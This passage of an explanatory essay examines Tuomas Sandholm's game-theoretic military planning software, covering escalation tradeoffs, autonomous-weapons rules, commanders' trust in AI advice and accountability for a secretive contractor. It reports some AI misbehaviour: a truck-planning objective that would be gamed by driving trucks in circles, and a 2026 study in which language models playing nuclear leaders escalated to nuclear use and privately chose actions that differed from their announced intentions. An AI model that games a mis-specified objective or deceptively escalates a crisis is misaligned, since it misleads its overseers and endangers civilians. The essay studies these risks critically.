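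The same division of labor is harder to apply to war. Suppose plan A would lose two aircraft and carry a 10 percent risk that the fighting spreads, while plan B would lose five aircraft with a 2 percent risk. To compare them, the software needs a number, *W*, for how many lost aircraft would be as bad as the fighting spreading. Plan A's expected loss is then 2 + 0.10*W* and plan B's is 5 + 0.02*W*, so plan B is better whenever *W* is above 37.5. A general, a president and an ally could each give a different number, and none of them could easily defend it. In Sandholm's favor, a commander who chooses between the plans by instinct is also weighing escalation against aircraft, and writing the number down at least lets others challenge it.

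The 10 percent risk is a prediction rather than a goal. If the true risk under plan A is 5 percent, the break-even value of *W* rises to 100. A staff that had set *W* at 60 should then switch from plan B to plan A, even though its values haven't changed. Sandholm's 2017 version allows for this better than the 2025 one, because modeling covers facts as well as goals.

The software also needs the enemy's goals as input whenever the two sides' interests aren't exactly opposed. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told 80,000 Hours that contests between nuclear powers depend less on which side is stronger than on which cares more about the outcome and will run greater risks. Each side has a reason to exaggerate how much it cares, so planners may never learn how much the enemy really does, which is what they most need to know. The kidney exchange has a mild version of this problem. According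 to Coconote, hospitals often matched patients locally before turning to the national exchange, which worked against the best national result, though they weren't trying to defeat the exchange.

In *Reading Benjamin Recht's The Irrational Decision*, Rushton rejects the idea that enough data analysis could optimize public policy. His example is public art, where he thinks numerical targets could lead to worse choices. The objection is strongest when people can't state in advance what they want, and weaker for a narrow problem such as fighter tactics. Sandholm seems to rely on such narrow cases. According to Coconote's summary, he says that his defense work follows existing Defense Department policy and that air-to-air combat avoids dilemmas about civilians. That is a reasonable answer for a fight over open sea, but it doesn't cover nuclear deterrence, which is also on his list of uses and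 puts civilians at risk. Someone also has to translate department policy into numerical payoffs, and whoever does so makes some of the value judgments.

### Misaligned goals and nuclear war

Fridman asked Sandholm in 2018 about AI systems that pursue goals different from people's. Sandholm called this "a fairly theoretical worry" that he had never seen cause trouble in a real application. The closest case came in the late 1980s, when he was building transportation planning software and someone suggested that it maximize the use of the trucks. Sandholm showed him that the best solution under that objective would be to fill the trucks and drive them in circles without delivering anything, and Sandholm never adopted it. He acknowledged that an AI with the wrong objective would do more harm than a person who pursued it halfheartedly and with some common sense.

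This story is less reassuring than Sandholm suggests. He caught the mistake easily because trucks driving in circles are obviously useless. A war plan built on a slightly wrong objective could look sensible, especially if officers expect the software's best plans to be hard to understand.

Nuclear war worried Sandholm much more, and he named it and climate change as the two biggest threats to humanity. Under the standard theory of mutually assured destruction, a small table is enough to show that neither superpower gains by striking first, but he considered the theory too coarse for the present. Smaller nuclear weapons have lowered the threshold for use, and smaller countries or even non-state groups might acquire a nuclear weapon. He thought the danger was perhaps greater than ever.

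He also predicted that AI would make the world much safer. When Fridman asked how, he talked about misaligned goals but gave no mechanism. Software that models escalation might help by showing leaders which moves would make a crisis worse. But in a November 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Winter-Levy and his colleague Nikita Lalwani argued that AI could encourage arms races and riskier nuclear postures and force leaders to respond dangerously fast. Leaders might then have no time to use such software.

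Sandholm told Fridman that he doesn't mind an irrational opponent in a zero-sum game such as poker, because "that's even better for me." That reassurance doesn't apply in a nuclear crisis, where an opponent's mistake could be a disaster for both sides.

### Ukraine, and whether his views have changed

When Koppel asked Sandholm in 2023 whether the company's work was reaching Ukraine's military, Sandholm said he couldn't comment. Koppel then suggested that what the Pentagon did with the work was none of the company's business. "Well, it is our business," Sandholm replied. "I just can't talk about it!" He confirmed only that the principles behind the poker programs now apply to military strategy, operations and tactics in general. His refusal to comment doesn't indicate whether the work was reaching Ukraine, since a contractor bound by secrecy would have to give the same answer either way.

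Sandholm has sounded more confident over the years. In a 2024 *Pittsburgh Quarterly* profile quoted by Buteau, he said flatly that "AI can make better decisions than humans," which he had called a belief in 2018. The fear he emphasized most also changed, from nuclear war and climate change to falling behind China, but he was answering different questions and may well hold all three fears. He was still looking for ways to apply his methods to climate change in 2020, according to Aalto University's *Tuomas Sandholm applies game theory in his companies* (2020), though the market studies he commissioned had found no "killer application." Nuclear escalation came up again in the 2025 interview.

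Sandholm gave at least two invited talks in 2026, both at workshops at machine-learning conferences. The April listing at ICLR, *Invited talk by Tuomas Sandholm* (2026), gives no subject. The July talk at ICML, *New Results on Real-Time Reasoning in Imperfect-Information Games* (2026), has a technical title, and its listing doesn't mention war. Neither listing suggests that his views on military AI have changed.

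## What ethical questions does this work raise?

Press coverage of Sandholm's programs has often confused planning software, which only gives advice, with autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human decisions once someone switches them on.

### From poker to "killer robots"

The confusion is older than Strategy Robot. In February 2017, weeks after Libratus won its match, Digital Trends' *Can AI smart enough to play poker be weaponized without turning Terminator?* began with Sandholm's remark to Time magazine that the technology might help with military planning. It noted that the military was divided between using AI to assist people and building autonomous forces, then concentrated on the autonomous forces. It quoted General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, on "a wholly robotic system" that decides whether to kill, which is nothing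 like Libratus. Sandholm had given Libratus a 50-50 chance of winning, which the article misread as a sign that it was far too unreliable for battle. Even odds against four top professionals indicate great skill, not a failure rate of one half. The article was more convincing when it observed that hold'em's uncertainty comes from a deck of 52 cards, while combat has countless unknowns.

In January 2019, nextpit's *Libratus, the poker playing AI bot, has been drafted* correctly described the Army work as simulations and wargames, but it also reported an Army official's separate comments about autonomous weapons and ended by asking readers whether "killer robots" were becoming a reality. Monch discussed only training, where it expected AI to make computer-controlled enemies less predictable. It called such training risk-free. The exercise itself is, but any bad habits officers learn from it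 could be dangerous in war.

The 2023 CBS News report correctly presented Strategy Robot's work as help with decisions. But it also described the company as "filling in the gaps of imperfect information," and Koppel asked whether "that kind of information" was going to Ukraine, as if the software supplied intelligence. Game-theoretic software can choose good actions without uncovering hidden information, as Libratus did when it played poker well without discovering its opponents' cards.

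Koppel's questions are the closest this coverage comes to criticism of Strategy Robot. There seems to be little published criticism of the company, perhaps because so few details of its products are public. Most of the ethical debate is about military AI in general, and how much of it applies to Strategy Robot depends on what its software does and how the military uses it.

### Do the rules for autonomous weapons apply?

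CBS also overstated the rules when it told viewers that US policy insists on human oversight at all times. The main rule, the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The 2012 version neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a "human in the loop," as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out, and the 2023 revision kept the same approach. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. The directive also calls for realistic tests against adversaries who adapt.

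Planning software appears to fall outside these rules, because the directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems." A program that recommends a strike plan to a staff would need no senior review, even if the plan largely determines who gets killed. If the military connected the program to armed drones and let it assign their targets in flight, the program would presumably become part of a weapon system.

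This boundary may not hold. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* cites "agentic warfare," Scale AI's term for AI that plans and carries out actions in several steps and proposes courses of action to commanders. According to the article, it is unclear where such systems fall under the directive, and autonomy will probably spread across networks of connected systems, which would make rules about individual weapons less useful. An officer might approve every target separately after software had decided which targets to consider and in what order.

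There is good reason to treat advice differently, though, because staffs also rely on weather models and supply software, and a rule covering everything that influences an attack would send all of it through a review designed for weapons. The officers who authorize an attack must still follow the law of war. The Pentagon's five ethical principles for AI, which the directive reproduces, also apply beyond weapons. They make personnel responsible for the AI they use and call for them to understand how it works and test it for defined uses, but they don't require approval from three senior officials. A narrower rule could require independent review only of software that ranks lethal options, and a new review whenever the software's objectives or model of the enemy change. The directive already requires something similar when an autonomous weapon's algorithms or intended targets change substantially.

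On June 5, 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, as part of a push to adopt AI faster. A week later, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary about the risks that a rapid rewrite could pose to US troops and allies. He asked what protections there would be if the new version shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment. The deadline was September 3, but no new version has appeared, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has finished one.

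The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed its own rules in a draft defense bill in June, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The bill would write the existing review into law, require records of the data and logic behind target selection, and create a repository of failures and near misses. It would bar AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not from nuclear targeting. Software that models nuclear deterrence, one of the uses Sandholm has listed, would presumably remain legal.

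The Pentagon is also organizing an Autonomous Warfare Command, and an internal memo set near-term deadlines for that work (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A command that operates large numbers of autonomous weapons would need software to plan their use, which could make it harder to separate planning from target selection.

### Should commanders trust advice they can't check?

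Craig Martell, who headed the Pentagon's digital and AI office in 2023, asked CBS viewers to imagine a commander whose AI recommends action A when all of the commander's training points to action B. He thought the choice would depend on further training, because a commander used to trusting the machine might follow it, while one used to distrusting it would not. CBS called this answer "a gigantic waffle" with some truth in it. Martell did not explain how a commander could tell whether the AI's recommendations are reliable.

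Jason Les's trust in Libratus grew over thousands of hands of real poker. Military exercises could also provide many repetitions, but only in a simulator, so commanders might learn to trust software that has mastered only the simulator.

Game-solving software adds another difficulty, because its best advice is often random. Les told CBS that an AI can plan to play a certain hand "13% of the time," a more complex strategy than a person can manage. In the two-site game, the 3/4 mix leaves the more valuable site open on one day in four, which will look like a mistake to the commander. The guarantee holds only if the commander follows that advice anyway. If the commander overrules the software on each of those days, Blue is back to always defending that site, and its average loss rises from 0.75 points to 1.

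But a commander who knows that the second site is worth 3 points has good reason to object, ideally by correcting the model's values before the software makes its random choice. After that, the commander should accept the choice even when it looks odd. This works only if commanders can read the model, so the Pentagon's 2026 demand for understandable plans matters for accountability as well as convenience.

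Research on decision support gives other reasons for caution. In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) report that few tactical or operational models have ever been adequately validated, except those based on physics. They also warn that more data can't remove all uncertainty about an enemy, just as it can't reveal an opponent's next move in rock-paper-scissors. This second problem is more serious for software that tries to predict the enemy than for an equilibrium strategy, which is meant to hold up against any reply, but the validation problem affects both. Probasco and colleagues recommend giving each system a clearly defined job and testing it on that. By that standard, software for fighter tactics would be easier to justify than software for a whole campaign or for nuclear deterrence.

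Paul Scharre argues in CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026) that as war speeds up, people won't be able to supervise everything AI does and will have to trust it. In 2003, the Army's Patriot air defense system shot down two friendly aircraft, killing crew members. People were in the loop both times, but they trusted the system too much, and automation contributed to their failure to understand what it was doing. After the second shootdown, the military effectively stopped using Patriot for the rest of the Iraq invasion, which left the Army without a system it needed.

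Planners usually have more time than air defense crews. They can compare several plans or ask a red team to attack the one the software recommends. They lose much of this advantage if they use the software to replan during a battle, a use Strategy Robot mentioned in its Air Force proposal. Ignoring good advice can also lead to deaths, and Sandholm bases his case for oversight in both directions on how often people make mistakes. A sensible test would record how often commanders wrongly reject the software's advice as well as how often they wrongly accept it.

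### Could the software make escalation more likely?

A widely reported study of AI in nuclear crises tested language models, not software that looks for equilibria. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, both sides moved at the same time. Each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced a choice with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, and the opponent couldn't tell that it was unintended.

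| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it reached strategic nuclear threats | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident worsened a choice that was already extreme. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so the experiment can't fully separate the effects of the two.

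The study's best-known figure is 95 percent, the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, such as alerts and threats. That figure doesn't measure actual use, but Payne wrote in *Shall we play a game?* (2026) that models also used tactical nuclear weapons in almost all the games. When one model used them, its opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

These results are weak evidence about Strategy Robot, because a language model draws on patterns in the text it learned from, while a game solver escalates or backs down according to the payoffs and probabilities in its model. Suppose that backing down is worth 0 points, pressing on gains 100 if there is no war, and a war loses 200, as in Ganzfried's naval game. If the chance of war is *q*, pressing on is worth 100(1 − *q*) − 200*q*, so the solver recommends it whenever *q* is below one third. If the planners set the loss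 from a war at 2,000 points, the limit falls to about 5 percent. Somebody has to build any nuclear taboo into the software, but a staff can inspect and change these numbers more easily than a language model's learned tendencies.

A solver might also bluff, as the poker programs do. It could recommend a nuclear alert when Blue has no intention of attacking. In a crisis, an accident or a misunderstanding could turn that bluff into a war.

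AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (June 2026) responds to the fears that Payne's study raised. It argues that no leader would let a machine make the most important decision of their life, or blindly follow its advice. It adds that US law calls for a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, and that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in 2024 never to give AI the authority to launch. It describes arms races, miscalculation and faster weapons as more serious dangers. Maneuvering hypersonic missiles, for example, could cut the time for a decision from 15–30 minutes to less than ten. The commentary wrongly describes the 95 percent figure as the rate at which models "reached for the nuclear trigger."

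Payne agrees that "no one's handing nuclear codes to ChatGPT." He is more concerned about AI that advises strategists and about combat decisions well below the nuclear level. A leader's self-confidence offers less protection in these cases. A president could reject a machine's recommendation without knowing that software had also produced the staff's short list of options.

Software could also help prevent a war. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the introduction to a collection of essays, suggests that AI could help leaders pick out an opponent's real signals and choose responses that calm a crisis. But it warns about overconfidence and about satellites and networks that serve both conventional and nuclear forces. Attacking them might help in a conventional battle but look like preparation for a nuclear strike. Planning software that models only the conventional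 battle would leave out this danger when weighing the benefit of an attack. If its model included the enemy's nuclear fears, it could warn against the attack.

That use is most promising before a crisis, when planners have time to question the model. Time also lets people catch false alarms. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, a bear at a military base in Minnesota triggered alerts across the region. A Wisconsin airfield mistakenly sounded the alarm that meant war had begun, but an officer caught the error before nuclear-armed interceptors took off. The essays' contributors are pessimistic about how new technologies will affect stability overall in the short to medium term.

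### Who can hold a secret contractor to account?

The offices that buy Strategy Robot's software can test it, and Congress can ask questions in private, but the public has little information with which to judge it. Official oversight may also be weak. In *The Business of Military AI*, Toh and Ayoub (2026) argue that basic facts about the Pentagon's AI, including whether it works, often stay hidden from both Congress and the public. Companies own many of the systems, so the Pentagon may lack the data to check them. The department has also cut back testing, and its 2026 budget request would cut the main weapons-testing office by two thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. Toh and Ayoub focus mainly on targeting, surveillance and drones, but their point about secrecy also applies to Strategy Robot, which has no public test results for its military software.

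The military has reasons for secrecy, since an enemy who knew its plans could prepare for them. This argument is weaker for an equilibrium strategy. In the two-site game, Red gains nothing from knowing Blue's 3/4 mix, as long as Red doesn't know what Blue will do that day. Blue has more reason to hide the model, which contains the value of each site and the limits of its defenses. Blue must also hide any strategy that departs from the equilibrium to exploit a particular enemy, because that enemy could exploit it in return. But the Pentagon could publish how often the software's plans beat expert red teams, and whether anyone independent ran the tests, without revealing a plan or a model.

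The company is unlikely to be much of a check on how the military uses its software. Sandholm told CBS that what the Pentagon does with the work is the company's business, but the White House memorandum tells agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, or substantially change it without the government's approval. When Anthropic tried to keep the military from using its Claude model for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, the Pentagon insisted on being free to use it for any lawful purpose, as Toh and Ayoub describe. The Pentagon's position has a democratic argument in its favor, since voters can replace a president but not a contractor's chief executive, though this is less convincing when voters and Congress can't find out how well the software works.

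Sandholm's two roles raise a separate concern, because a professor who owns a company could steer publicly funded research toward problems the company needs to solve, or delay publishing results that have commercial value. There is no public evidence that Sandholm has done either. His published research is also much easier to scrutinize than his company's products, because critics can check the proofs and competitors can build on the methods. Sandholm disclosed his stake in the company in the Pluribus paper, but disclosure doesn't settle who may profit from publicly funded research. Carnegie Mellon could answer much of that question, without revealing military plans, by publishing any license that gives the company rights to the fellowship's results.
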